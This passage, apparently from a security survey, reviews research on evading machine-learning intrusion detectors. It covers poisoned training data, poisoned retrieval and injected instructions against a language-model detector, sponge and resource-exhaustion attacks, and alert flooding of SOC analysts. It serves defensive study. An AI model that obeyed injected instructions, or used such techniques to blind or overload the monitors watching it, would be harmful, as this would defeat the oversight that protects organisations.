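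An attacker who can only choose among genuine records, not alter them, seems to have much less power. Nassiri and colleagues tested an attacker who could select up to 20% of a detector's training examples, but only from real, correctly labelled records. The attacker picked those closest to the opposite class to confuse the model near the boundary between classes. Accuracy did not decline systematically, even on the 10% of test records nearest the boundary. They caution that other selection rules might work better. They also measured average accuracy, which could easily hide the error on one chosen example. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theory of correctly labelled poison concerns that kind of error.

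### Poisoned memory

A neural network trained only on new attacks tends to lose its ability to recognise old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is a replay buffer, a store of old examples that the system mixes into each round of training. An intruder who corrupts the buffer once can influence every later round.

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested this on CIC-IDS2017. They taught a detector eight classes of traffic in four stages of two classes each. Without replay, its final accuracy was 0.52% because it retained only the last two classes. With a replay buffer holding 10% of the earlier records, its accuracy was 99.94%. The attacker in the study can write to the buffer by breaking into the storage or the process that labels new examples, but cannot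 touch the model.

In one attack, Ariffin and colleagues gave every stored example a wrong label. Accuracy fell to about 0.5%, whether the buffer held 1% or 10% of the earlier records. The paper's abstract calls this a collapse at a "1% budget", but the 1% is the size of the buffer, and the attacker had corrupted all of it. Having no buffer gives almost the same result. The attack would be obvious, because nearly all normal traffic would set off alerts.

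The second attack planted a backdoor. Ariffin and colleagues gave some stored examples unusual gaps between packets and labelled them benign. An intruder can produce such gaps in real traffic by pacing the packets. In six of nine tests, the detector then accepted an estimated 95% to 100% of attacks with the same timing. The other three tests gave impossible estimates of 150% to 220%. The researchers had compared the errors of the poisoned and clean models instead of counting accepted attacks, and in some tests errors from other causes inflated the result.

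Overall accuracy was 99.9% with the smallest buffer and 97.8% with the largest. Attacks carrying the trigger probably explain most of the difference. If a tenth of the test records in each targeted class had the trigger and the detector missed nearly all of them, overall accuracy would fall to about 97.8% even if accuracy on other traffic stayed the same. Someone who watches only overall accuracy could easily miss a backdoor like this.

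### Poisoned context

Some newer detectors use tabular foundation models, which have already learned from many other tables and need no training on a particular network. The model receives a set of labelled examples, called the context, along with each record it has to classify. An attacker who can write to the context can change the detector's behaviour without waiting for it to be retrained.

Nassiri and colleagues gave two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, 2,000 labelled network records as context. They assumed an attacker could alter some of these records, but did not specify how. The attacker set certain features to a fixed value and labelled the altered records benign. With only ten altered records, TabPFN-2.5 accepted 96% of malicious test records that carried the same values, and TabICL accepted 99.7%. Even when the attacker altered 20% of the context, both models still classified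 more than 99.8% of clean records correctly.

The trigger was conspicuous, however, because it set features ten standard deviations above their average, which for the office computer would mean 200 megabytes in an hour. A basic check on the range of values in the context would find it, and an intruder may be unable to produce such values in real traffic. The trigger never worked on XGBoost, a conventional model that combines many decision trees, but XGBoost had trained on clean data, so the experiment does not show that conventional models resist this backdoor better. Poisoning the context does not change the model's parameters, so a defender who finds and removes the bad records also removes the backdoor.

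### Poisoned knowledge

A detector based on a language model can look up similar past traffic before it classifies a new record. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built one in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*. It describes each record in words, retrieves the five most similar entries from a knowledge base of 2,000 and gives them to Mistral-7B, a small language model. The attacker inserts descriptions of real attacks, labelled as benign, into the knowledge base. Apurba and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this through outside threat-intelligence feeds or knowledge bases that several security teams share.

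Their defence compares each entry with the typical entry for every class. If an entry labelled benign looks more like an attack than like benign traffic, the system moves it down the ranking. The table shows the macro-F1 score, which averages the F1-score over all classes, so rare attacks count as much as common traffic.

| Share of poisoned entries | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
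| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

At poisoning rates of 5% and above, the detector did no better with the defence than without it. The paper reports a "recovery" of 57% at the highest rate, measured by comparing the defended score with the score on clean data. The undefended detector scored 62% on the same measure. Apurba and colleagues explain that moving suspicious entries down the ranking can push useful ones out of the top five.

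One or two poisoned entries had no effect, presumably because the model usually received them with several clean ones. Prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions to the language model in a retrieved entry, showed a similar pattern. The hidden instructions changed between 35% and 55% of answers when the model received only that entry, but at most 2.4% when it also received four clean ones.

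These results are hard to generalize because the detector was so weak. On the same test records, XGBoost scored 0.678, two and a half times the language model's score on clean data. An attacker can do little to lower the accuracy of a detector that is already usually wrong, and a stronger language model might detect the false labels or reproduce them more consistently.

### Training across many sites

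Organisations can also use federated learning to train a detector together without sharing their traffic. Each site trains a model on its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the models and returns the result to every site. An intruder who controls one site can exaggerate the effect of that site's data in the model it sends. The site can then have more influence than its share of the traffic would suggest, although in theory pooling data dilutes one intruder's influence.

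*Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, from the security company F-Secure, describes this kind of attack on a detector that learns how unusual it is for one program to start another. A participating computer adds many rare but irrelevant program launches to its local model. These fill the bottom of the range of scores and lower all the thresholds for what counts as anomalous, so the launch the attacker plans looks less unusual. The server can easily catch some manipulation by discarding any model that contains negative values. This attack is harder to spot because the attacker doesn't have to change the data about the planned launch.

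An attacker may be able to poison a shared model without controlling any participant in its training. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020), Nguyen and colleagues tested this on detectors for household devices. The gateway in each home trains a local model, and the attacker controls only some of the devices behind the gateways. These devices send small amounts of malicious traffic while the gateways are learning, and the uncompromised gateways pass its effect on to the combined model. Using traffic from 46 kinds of device, the researchers planted a backdoor in the combined model despite existing defences against poisoning.

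### Retraining as a remedy and as a way in

In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment, retraining with correct labels removed most of the effect of outdated disguises. An organisation that trains on whatever its detector accepts cannot count on correct labels. If a disguised attack gets through, it enters the training data as normal traffic, so successful evasion can turn into poisoning without further effort by the intruder. Rubinstein and colleagues' detector learned this way, and three weekly updates were enough to ruin it.

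The source of the labels therefore matters more than how often the detector retrains. If the labels come from a trusted source, frequent retraining makes an intruder's surrogate model outdated sooner and attackers cannot flip labels, though clean-label poisoning remains possible. When the detector trains on its own decisions, frequent retraining also gives a patient attacker more chances to shift its behavior gradually.

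A tool that triggers retraining when it detects drift gives an intruder another target. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, examine attacks on malware drift detectors. They note that drift detectors differ in purpose and technique from the classifiers they support, so an attack that fools the classifier may not fool the drift detector.

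A defender can make retraining safer by testing every new model on a fixed set of attacks before using it. For the backbone detector, the defender could simulate a flood on each route, as the researchers did, and compare the share of missed floods with the original 3.67%. Comparing each model with the previous week's would be less useful, because the boiling-frog attacker relies on small weekly changes. The fixed test would probably have exposed the gradual attack well before the detector was missing half of all floods. It would not expose a backdoor unless one of the test attacks happened to carry the trigger.

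## Tests on running systems: exhausting a detector's computing power

A detector tested on recorded traffic can take as long as it needs over each record, but on a live network, packets keep arriving while it works. An intruder who slows the detector may get an attack past it without disguising the attack or altering the training data. Researchers have tested this on working detectors since at least 2003. Most of those detectors relied on signatures or hand-written rules, but a learned detector needs the same packet capture and connection tracking before its model can run.

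### A fixed budget for each event

Suppose a detector can handle 10,000 ordinary events a second, or one every 0.1 milliseconds. The network produces 8,000 a second, so a fifth of the detector's capacity is spare. An attacker then adds a few events that each take 100 milliseconds, a thousand times as long. The detector processes events in order of arrival, and when its buffer is full it drops new ones, regardless of how long they would take to process.

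| Costly events a second | Share of all events | Work arriving each second | Events never examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 seconds | none |
| 2 | 0.02% | 1.0 seconds | none |
| 5 | 0.06% | 1.3 seconds | 23% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1.8 seconds | 44% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 5.8 seconds | 83% |

With ten slow-to-process events a second, the detector receives 1.8 seconds of work every second, so it can process only 1/1.8 of the events, or 56%. A bigger buffer only postpones the loss, since one with room for 100,000 events would fill in about 28 seconds.

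How much dropped events help an intruder depends on how many events the detector needs to raise an alert. Suppose an intrusion consists of ten events and the detector drops 44% of events at random. It misses the intrusion 0.03% of the time if any one of the ten would trigger an alert, but 99.7% of the time if it has to match all ten.

Designers can also decide in advance what work a detector will skip. It can examine only a sample of events, such as every second one, or drop its most computationally demanding analyses under load. Smith, Estan and Jha (2006), in *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, describe earlier proposals that abort any operation that takes abnormally long or restart the whole detector. They object that such measures leave periodic gaps in detection.

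Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, distinguish systems that fail open from those that fail closed. A detector that only reads copies of packets always fails open, because traffic keeps flowing when the detector stops. A detector in the traffic's path can fail closed and block whatever it cannot inspect in time. Blocking stops the intrusion, but it also lets anyone who can overload the detector cut off the organisation's own traffic.

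### Filling the connection table

A detector keeps an entry in memory for each conversation it follows between two machines. Each machine tracks only its own connections, but the detector has to track everyone's. TCP, the protocol that carries most such conversations, lets a connection stay silent indefinitely, so the detector can't rely on connections closing to free its memory. Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that an attacker can open large numbers of meaningless connections until the memory runs out.

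The usual remedy is to delete idle entries. Suppose a detector has room for 1,000,000 connections and deletes them after five idle minutes. An attacker then needs about 3,300 new connections a second to keep the table full, which takes only about a megabit a second if each connection requires one minimal packet. Cutting the limit to 30 seconds means the attacker needs ten times as many connections a second, but an intruder can now make the detector lose track of the real attack by pausing for 31 seconds between packets. Ptacek and Newsham call this the "Sneakers" attack, after a film in which a burglar moves too slowly to set off the alarm.

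They based these arguments on how detectors work. They say in their abstract that four commercial products were vulnerable to every kind of attack in the paper, but the tests they list cover only how the products reassembled traffic, not exhaustion. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, found that Bro, an open-source detector now called Zeek, used about 500 bytes of memory for each random connection request. They calculated that at 1,200 requests a second, even 4 gigabytes would run out within two hours.

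### Forcing the worst case

Crosby and Wallach's main attack used far less traffic. Bro stored its records in a hash table, which uses a formula to assign each record to one of many lists. Lookups are fast as long as the lists stay short. Because the formula was public and predictable, an attacker could choose 65,536 packets whose records all went into the same list. Bro checked each new record against the whole list, so adding them all took about two billion comparisons.

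The attack cut Bro's speed from 1,200 packets a second to 24. In live tests, a stream of 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, made Bro drop 31% of packets, or 71% when the researchers sent the packets in a more damaging order. At ten times that rate, Bro dropped 78%. The losses came in bursts because Bro repeatedly fell behind and dropped nearly everything while it caught up. An intruder whose packets arrived during a burst would therefore have had a much better chance of escaping detection than the averages suggest.

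But the network was otherwise idle, so the dropped packets were the attacker's own, and the tests show only indirectly how much of a real intrusion Bro would have missed. The researchers also set Bro to look only for port scans and shortened one of its waiting times from five minutes to 30 seconds. The attack needs forged source addresses, which some internet providers block.

The defence is universal hashing, in which the detector picks its formula at random when it starts and keeps it secret, so an attacker cannot work out which packets will collide. In Crosby and Wallach's benchmark on data too large for the processor's fast memory, a universal hash processed 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for the simplest insecure hash. The gap was much wider for data already in fast memory, but they argue that newly arrived packets are rarely stored there.

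### Backtracking in Snort

Smith and colleagues did send real intrusions during their attack on Snort, a widely used signature detector. A Snort rule can require several strings to appear in order, and if a later string is missing, Snort goes back and tries every other place where the earlier ones match. If a packet contains each of a rule's first three strings 100 times but lacks the fourth, Snort looks for the fourth string a million times (100 × 100 × 100).

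About 8% of more than 3,800 rules were vulnerable to some degree. The worst made Snort 1.5 million times slower than average when it joined two packets before inspecting them. Joining the packets made processing take almost 16 times longer. Without it, Snort was still about 96,000 times slower, taking roughly three seconds to process a full-sized packet.

In the live test, the researchers launched 300 copies of an exploit used by the Nimda worm over five minutes, amid ordinary traffic at 10 megabits a second. Meanwhile, they sent a few of the packets that take the detector a lot of computation to process.

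| Costly packets sent | Bandwidth | Exploits detected out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 300 |
| Two every 60 seconds | 0.4 kbps | 220 |
| Two every 15 seconds | 1.6 kbps | 6 |
| One every 5 seconds | 2.4 kbps | 4 |
| One every 3 seconds | 4.0 kbps | 0 |
| One every 3 seconds, with the fix | 4.0 kbps | 300 |

The only signs of trouble were heavy processor use and an occasional port-scan warning from Snort. The set-up probably favoured the attacker in the middle rows. Each exploit arrived one byte at a time, a second apart, so even a short outage could make Snort miss a byte it needed. The slow delivery matters less in the fifth row, where Snort was busy almost continuously.

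The fix is memoisation, which means storing results to avoid recomputing them. If part of a rule has already failed from one position in the packet, it will fail from there again, so Snort records the position and skips it. In the example above, this cuts the searches for the fourth string from a million to 100. With further optimisations, Snort processed the worst attack about six times more slowly than average traffic, which is no slower than it processes ordinary email traffic. Memory use rose by less than 0.1%, and detection did not change.

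Snort's developers adopted the fix. The official vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2006-6931* (2007), lists versions before 2.6.1 as affected and names "detection outage" as one consequence. But memoisation fixes only this weakness. In preliminary work, Smith and colleagues found another kind of packet that slowed Snort by a factor of up to 1,000 by triggering many rules at once.

### Handling cheap packets first

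Atre, Sadok and colleagues (2022), in *SurgeProtector*, changed the order in which a detector handles packets, seeking a defence that does not depend on finding each weakness in advance. Their scheduler estimates each packet's processing time relative to its size, handles the packets with the lowest ratio first and, when the buffer is full, drops those with the highest. In the queue example, such a detector would examine all 8,000 ordinary events each second and use the remaining fifth of the second for two of the slow ones.

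Atre and colleagues tested the new scheduler on Pigasus, an open-source detector built for fast networks, with 10 gigabits a second of ordinary traffic. When the original detector also received 0.1 gigabits a second of packets designed to be slow to reassemble, it lost about 5.9 gigabits a second of the ordinary traffic. With the new scheduler, it never lost more than 0.11 gigabits a second, even at higher attack rates. They also proved that, with this scheduler, an attacker has to send at least one bit for every bit of ordinary traffic displaced. The proof assumes that each packet's processing time is known in advance, but using estimates instead made little difference in simulations.

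The alternatives have more obvious drawbacks. Limiting how many out-of-order packets the detector holds also breaks some legitimate connections, even when the detector has spare capacity. Reserving a fixed amount of memory for each connection wastes most of that memory. Giving every sender an equal share of processing time fails because an attacker can forge many senders.

However, if a detector prioritizes traffic that needs the least computation, an intruder who can make the intrusion itself need a lot of computation might get it dropped first. If the detector reads only copies of the traffic, the original still reaches its target. Atre and colleagues measured how much ordinary traffic the detector lost, not how many intrusions it missed.

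### Timing an attack on memory

In *On the Security Risks of Memory Adaptation and Augmentation*, Nam, Lim and colleagues (2026) show how much an attacker can gain by studying the defence first. They attacked Cerberus, which runs on a network switch and blocks floods by counting packets. It uses thresholds, not a learned model. Because the switch has little memory, Cerberus shares it among several counting tasks, passes large counts to a slower processor and resets the counters at regular intervals.

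The attacker first sends test packets through the switch to other machines they control and notes which packets arrive. This reveals the blocking threshold and the timing of the resets. The attacker can then make many counters overflow at once, starve one task of memory, or send a flood just after a reset. On a real switch, Cerberus missed 78% of attack traffic with the first method, 50% with the second and 100% with the third.

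The same researchers had also tested Cerberus against floods that switched type at random every eight seconds. Cerberus adapted within eight seconds and then missed almost nothing. Testing only with such varied attacks would have made it look reliable, because the attacks were not adjusted to its timing. Nam and colleagues propose a redesign that spreads the counting over several layers, which makes it harder for an attacker to infer when each layer changes.

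### What learned detectors add

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CATO*, warn that models with high accuracy in the laboratory are often unusable on live traffic because running them, including capturing packets and computing features, takes too many computing resources. Some features take much less time to compute than others. In one test, computing one set of features from 50 packets took less time than computing another from 30.

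Wan and colleagues' system searches for good combinations of features and number of packets to read. Compared with popular ways of choosing features, it cut the delay before a prediction by a factor of up to 3,600, from several minutes to under a tenth of a second, and handled up to 3.7 times as much traffic without loss. They were optimising normal operation, not defending against an attacker. Reading fewer packets gives an attacker less computation to inflate, but an intruder who knows that the detector stops after ten packets could send ten normal ones before attacking.

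An attacker can also target the model itself. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, built inputs that make a neural network use as much time or energy as possible. They exploited two differences between inputs of the same size. The first is the number of tokens, the pieces into which a language model splits text. More tokens take more computation, and a single typing error in a 16-letter word could raise the count from four to seven. The second is the number of zeros an input produces inside the network. Some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros uses more energy.

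Sponge examples often increased the energy use and delay of language models by a factor of about 30. A 50-character input to Microsoft's online translator raised its response time from one millisecond to six seconds. Image models were less affected. The proposed defence is to set a limit based on the model's worst case and stop processing any input that exceeds it. For a detector, this again means choosing between failing open and failing closed, because the stopped input has no classification.

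An attacker who influences training can make the model expensive for every input. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, showed that controlling a few model updates is enough, for instance in federated learning. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) adapts a related attack to models that process sensor data. During the poisoned updates, training minimises:

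loss = ordinary loss − λ × energy

Here λ sets how strongly the attacker favours energy use, which depends on the number of nonzero values inside the network. The model stays accurate, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem. Cinà and colleagues found that the attack could cancel almost all the benefit of specialised hardware, and that repairing a poisoned model may be too expensive for most users.

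There is little evidence that these attacks work on intrusion detectors. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, describes attacks on language models, object detectors and networks that adapt their computation to the input. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) covers spiking networks, which communicate in brief pulses. A typical flow-based detector should be harder to attack because it reads a fixed number of features and does the same arithmetic on every record. An attacker can make it waste energy only if the hardware skips zeros. Models that read whole packets or logs as sequences are probably more vulnerable.

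### Cheap filters and expensive second stages

Many systems use a model that needs little computation to decide which inputs to send to one that needs more. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked such a design in traffic cameras, where one model finds vehicles and people and passes each to a second model. Reading a number plate took 32 times as much computation as recognising a person. Images altered to contain many false cars therefore multiplied the total computation by 1,254, while false people multiplied it by only 41.

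In a more realistic version of the system, throughput fell from 0.578 images a second to 0.006. Limiting the queues between models restored the speed, but the system then silently discarded 96.7% of detections. Filtering out low-confidence detections did not help, because the false ones had high confidence. The largest effects required full knowledge of the models. With surrogate models, the attack increased computation by a factor of at most 58 and delay by a factor of at most 17. The basic versions of the systems used untrained models, so their results are better evidence of what the design allows than of how a deployed camera would behave.

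Triage by a language model has the same two-stage structure because reading only the alerts costs far less than reading every event. The detector in the base-rate example examined 1,000,000 events a day and raised about 1,019 alerts. If a language model costs one cent per item, reading every event would cost $10,000 a day, and reading only the alerts would cost about $10. If the model reads one alert at a time and takes 20 seconds for each, it can read 4,320 a day, more than four times the usual number. But if an attacker triggers another 20,000 alerts in a day, the model can read only about a fifth of the total unless the organisation pays for five times the capacity. These figures are assumptions, not measurements from a working SOC.

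*Denial of Deadline* (2026) describes what can happen when the second stage falls behind. In its example, a fast model analyses video immediately and a slower, more accurate one in the cloud improves the answers. An attacker sends valid but complicated videos that need the slow model. The slow model's answers to other users then arrive too late and the system discards them, so the organisation pays for the slow model but gets only the fast one's accuracy. A triage system that has to decide within a minute whether to block a machine could fail in the same way.

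A language model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context length. If the limit is 100,000 tokens and each log line takes 50, the model can read 2,000 lines, or 20 seconds of activity on a server that writes 100 lines a second. An intruder can shorten this period by making the server write more lines. Summarising the log first would cover more time, but the summary may leave out the line that shows the intrusion, and it takes time for another model to write it.

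When the triage queue is full, the system can close the remaining alerts, block the machines involved or pass the alerts to human analysts, who can be overloaded too. A quota for each machine would stop one noisy computer from using up the whole budget. Quotas should work better inside an organisation than on the open internet, where forged addresses are easier to use. However, the intruder may control the computer that exceeds its quota, and the model would then leave most of that computer's alerts unread.

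## Measurements of alert queues and analysts: hiding attacks in noise

Even when the software keeps up, an alert does no good until someone reads and believes it. Analysts have limited time, and most of what they read is noise, meaning alerts that need no action.

An intruder can take advantage of this in three ways. The first is to make the attack resemble ordinary activity, for example by logging in with a stolen password, so that the detector has nothing to flag. The second is to spread the attack over time or over many accounts, so that no single step looks worth investigating. The slow theft in the running example does this, as does trying one password on each of 1,000 accounts instead of 1,000 passwords on one. The third is alert flooding, or causing so many false alerts that analysts overlook the real one. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021)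 calls flooding a proactive attack because the intruder creates the distraction instead of relying on existing inattention.

An intruder can also flood analysts with alerts to get them to raise the threshold. Suppose an intruder controls ten of the 1,000 office computers and uses harmless data to bring each one's traffic to 135 megabytes every hour. That adds 240 alerts a day to the usual 32. If the organisation raises the threshold from 130 to 140, the extra alerts stop, along with almost all the ordinary false alarms. The intruder can then steal 1,000 megabytes from one computer in 26 hours instead of 35. If the analysts exempt the ten noisy computers instead, the intruder can steal all 1,000 megabytes at once. The result resembles poisoning, but the operators change the detector themselves and the training data stays clean.

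### Four years of alerts at one SOC

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured how much noise a working SOC faces. They obtained 115.6 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a team of nine protects a network with more than 17,000 users. The alerts date from April 2018 to July 2022, with a gap in late 2020, and all come from the network monitor Zeek. The SOC team also received alerts from individual computers and commercial products, so its workload was larger than this dataset shows.

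Zeek raised about 134,000 alerts a day before the gap and 25,000 a day after it. By then the team had improved its rules and begun to automatically block the addresses behind some alerts. Automation handled 45% of the later alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes an automated investigation system, reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes for one high-severity alert. At ten minutes each, one day's remaining alerts would fill 287 eight-hour shifts, so nine people could have looked closely at only a small share.

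The researchers sorted the alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause | Share of alerts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | 0.01% | An attacker compromised a system or did damage |
| Attack attempt | 27.4% | An attacker tried and failed |
| Benign trigger | 48.9% | A rule worked as intended, but the activity was legitimate |
| Unknown | 23.7% | The researchers could not establish the cause |

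The 0.01% of alerts that were true came from only three attacks. Of these 1,114 alerts, 1,101 came from a break-in at one database server, mainly because the intruder used the server to attack computers elsewhere. The other two attacks produced 13 alerts, or about one in a million of all alerts. If the intruder on the database server had been quieter, the share of true alerts would have been far smaller.

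The other categories are imprecise too. Attack attempts include only what the automatic blocker identified with high confidence, nearly all of it scanning, so some of the unknown alerts are probably attempts as well. Of the 7.1 million benign triggers, 2.7 million came from penetration tests that the organisation had commissioned, and 2.6 million were notices that logging had failed, which are not security events.

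A failed attack can look much like a successful one on the network. Labeling it malicious in the training data may teach a detector to raise more alerts that need no response, while labeling it benign may teach the detector to ignore the early signs of an attack. Yang and colleagues recommend distinguishing successful attacks, attempts and benign triggers in both training and test data.

### What analysts call a false positive

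The term "benign trigger" comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which reports a survey of 20 SOC practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate.

Interviewees explained that these false positives mostly came from rules working as written. A rule that detects outdated versions of Java will fire constantly at a company that knowingly runs old software. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name included the words "drop table", which is also a database command. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the analysts could not switch the rule off because real attacks use the same words. A detector with a perfect score on a labelled dataset could produce the same alarms, because recognising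 them as harmless requires knowledge about the business that the traffic does not contain.

Commercial incentives also add noise. Interviewees said that analysts at SOCs that monitor other companies' networks pass on doubtful alarms to avoid appearing incompetent or risking a fine. SOCs also review alarms periodically with customers and adjust rules and thresholds to remove noise. Threshold manipulation would exploit this routine, though no interviewee quoted in the study describes an attacker doing so.

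### Testing the analysts

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) bears on Axelsson's expectation that analysts who see mostly false alarms will start ignoring all of them. The researchers recruited 52 people, mostly through computing courses and mailing lists at a university, and excluded one who failed an attention check. Each participant judged 50 simulated alarms about a user who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. They used a guide listing typical travel times and the risk of each location to decide whether to escalate each alarm to a senior analyst or dismiss it. Half of the alarms were false in one group, and 86% were false in the other. Participants did not know the false alarm rate or learn whether their answers were right.

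| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Decisions that were correct | 74% | 76% |
| Time for all alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The base rate explains most of the fall from 80% to 33%, which the researchers interpret as worse performance by the analysts. The first group escalated roughly 20% to 28% of the false alarms they saw. If the second group had judged each alarm the same way, only 30% to 40% of its escalations would have been correct, because it saw 43 false alarms and seven true ones. The extra time is better evidence that noise affects people, unless false alarms take longer to judge.

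Participants did not start ignoring alarms. Those in the noisier group caught a smaller share of the true alarms on average, 69% against 78%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with only seven true alarms, each miss lowered a participant's score by 14 percentage points. The sessions lasted about an hour, too short to measure the effect of months of false alarms. The 86% false alarm rate was also low compared with that of the queue in Illinois. The paper mentions an earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer. The effect appeared when 99% of the emails were harmless.

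Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 working analysts on six cases from their own SOC. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real security problem and explain why. They got 60 of the 72 decisions right, but gave a correct explanation for only 22. In one case, where the alarm came from a software developer's ordinary traffic, 11 analysts recognised it as false but only one could say what had caused it.

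The paper lists another case as a false alarm in its main table but as a true one in a footnote. If the footnote is right, the analysts made 54 correct decisions instead of 60. Either way, many of them seem to have judged alerts by whether they felt familiar. That usually works and saves time, but it helps an intruder whose alerts look like the ones analysts dismiss every day. In the two cases that were clearly real attacks, analysts dismissed the alarm four times out of 24 and left one answer blank. Several also complained of missing information that was available in the logs or the list of the company's computers.

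In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) saw similar habits when five junior analysts talked through 400 investigations. The analysts often relied on assumptions without checking all the relevant evidence, and moved between screens in no consistent order. The researchers then built a tool that organises the evidence for each alert. Four other analysts who used it gathered more of the relevant information about real attacks in fewer steps, though they completed only 36 investigations.

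### Does noise hide attacks, and do attackers create it?

Yang and colleagues could compare incident reports with the alert record for 11 successful attacks. Zeek's alerts did not reveal four of them, all of which involved compromised accounts. Three of the four raised no alerts, and the fourth raised only two unrelated ones. The intruders evaded detection by resembling legitimate users. Flooding cannot explain these misses, because there were no relevant alerts to hide.

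The team also found unauthorised cryptocurrency mining from one relevant alert on a day with 24,921 alerts, so a large queue doesn't always hide a single alert. But the record includes only attacks that somebody eventually discovered, and an attack whose alert nobody read could be among the unknown 24%.

The database break-in is a better example of how warnings get lost. About a month earlier, the same attacker had scanned the network on five days, and each scan raised one alert that led to nothing. The break-in, at 3:42 one morning, raised no alert. Two minutes later the server began scanning other machines and setting off alerts, but an analyst did not recognise the problem until 7:11. Over four hours the server produced 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine. The early hour probably contributed more to the delay than the number of alerts did. At this SOC, more attacks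 began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks during working hours. The researchers found no evidence that intruders chose their hours deliberately.

During the 2013 breach of the retailer Target, a detector raised an alarm about malware. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. They suggest that the security team may have been sceptical of the alarm, which is plausible but hard to prove. Antipov (2026), in *Поздравляем, ваш SOC ослеп* ("Congratulations, your SOC has gone blind"), reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had tested two companies and shown how thousands of false alarms let attackers in.

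An intruder can also hide in noise that the organisation produces itself. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that alerts related to AI use rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise.

There is much less evidence of attackers creating noise on purpose. The Illinois team's reports on 227 successful attacks since 2002 include some in which attackers flooded the network with traffic to distract the team from a break-in, and others in which they scanned extremely slowly. Yang and colleagues list both tactics among the reasons for long delays in detection, but do not say how many attacks used them. Most of these cases date from before 2011, when the team was understaffed and kept poor logs. The floods may have distracted the team by causing outages rather than by filling the alert queue.

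Tools that automate alert flooding have existed since at least 2001, when the FBI warned about one called Stick (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2008, *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*). Such tools read the public signatures of the detector Snort and send packets that match them. *RADAMS* (2021) notes that experiments confirmed that these decoy attacks work against Snort, but it distinguishes this from their effect on the people reading the alerts.

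That effect has mostly been studied through modelling. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) simulates a queue in which analysts take alerts in order and spend a fixed time on each, and finds that false positives of 1% to 16% substantially delay the genuine alerts. Standard queueing theory explains why so few false positives can cause such delays. Suppose one analyst needs ten minutes per alert and genuine alerts arrive at random, five an hour on average.

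| False alerts added per hour | Share of the analyst's time in use | Average wait before investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 25 minutes |
| 0.5 | 92% | 55 minutes |
| 0.8 | 97% | 145 minutes |
| 1 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit |

Both the simulation and this example start with no false alerts, unlike any real queue. Real teams also sort alerts by severity instead of handling them in the order they arrive, so an intruder would have to imitate severe ones.

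In Huang and Zhu's model, each new alert interrupts the analyst, who is assumed to make better decisions with more uninterrupted time. Suppose alerts arrive every five minutes, and the analyst recognises 40% of real attacks in five minutes but 95% in ten. Inspecting every alert catches 40% of attacks. Hiding every second alert gives the analyst ten minutes for each of the others and catches 47.5%. Hiding two out of three catches only about 32%, assuming that inspections longer than ten minutes bring no further gain. Huang and Zhu conclude that some deliberate inattention reduces risk, but they base this on assumptions about human accuracy and did not observe a SOC under attack. An intruder who worked out which alerts the system hides could also time the real attack so that its alert is hidden.

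### Reducing the queue without hiding the attack

Throttling limits how many alerts of one kind reach the analyst. In Tedesco and Aickelin's version, each kind of alert receives two tokens a second and can hold up to 20. Each alert that gets through uses one token, and when none are left, further alerts are only counted. They warn that throttling alone can help the attacker by discarding important alerts, so they combine it with alert correlation, which links alerts that could be steps of the same attack. Their system uses a map of the network's weaknesses to work out which step could lead to which, and gives each step its own tokens so that a flood of one kind of alert does not use up the tokens for another.

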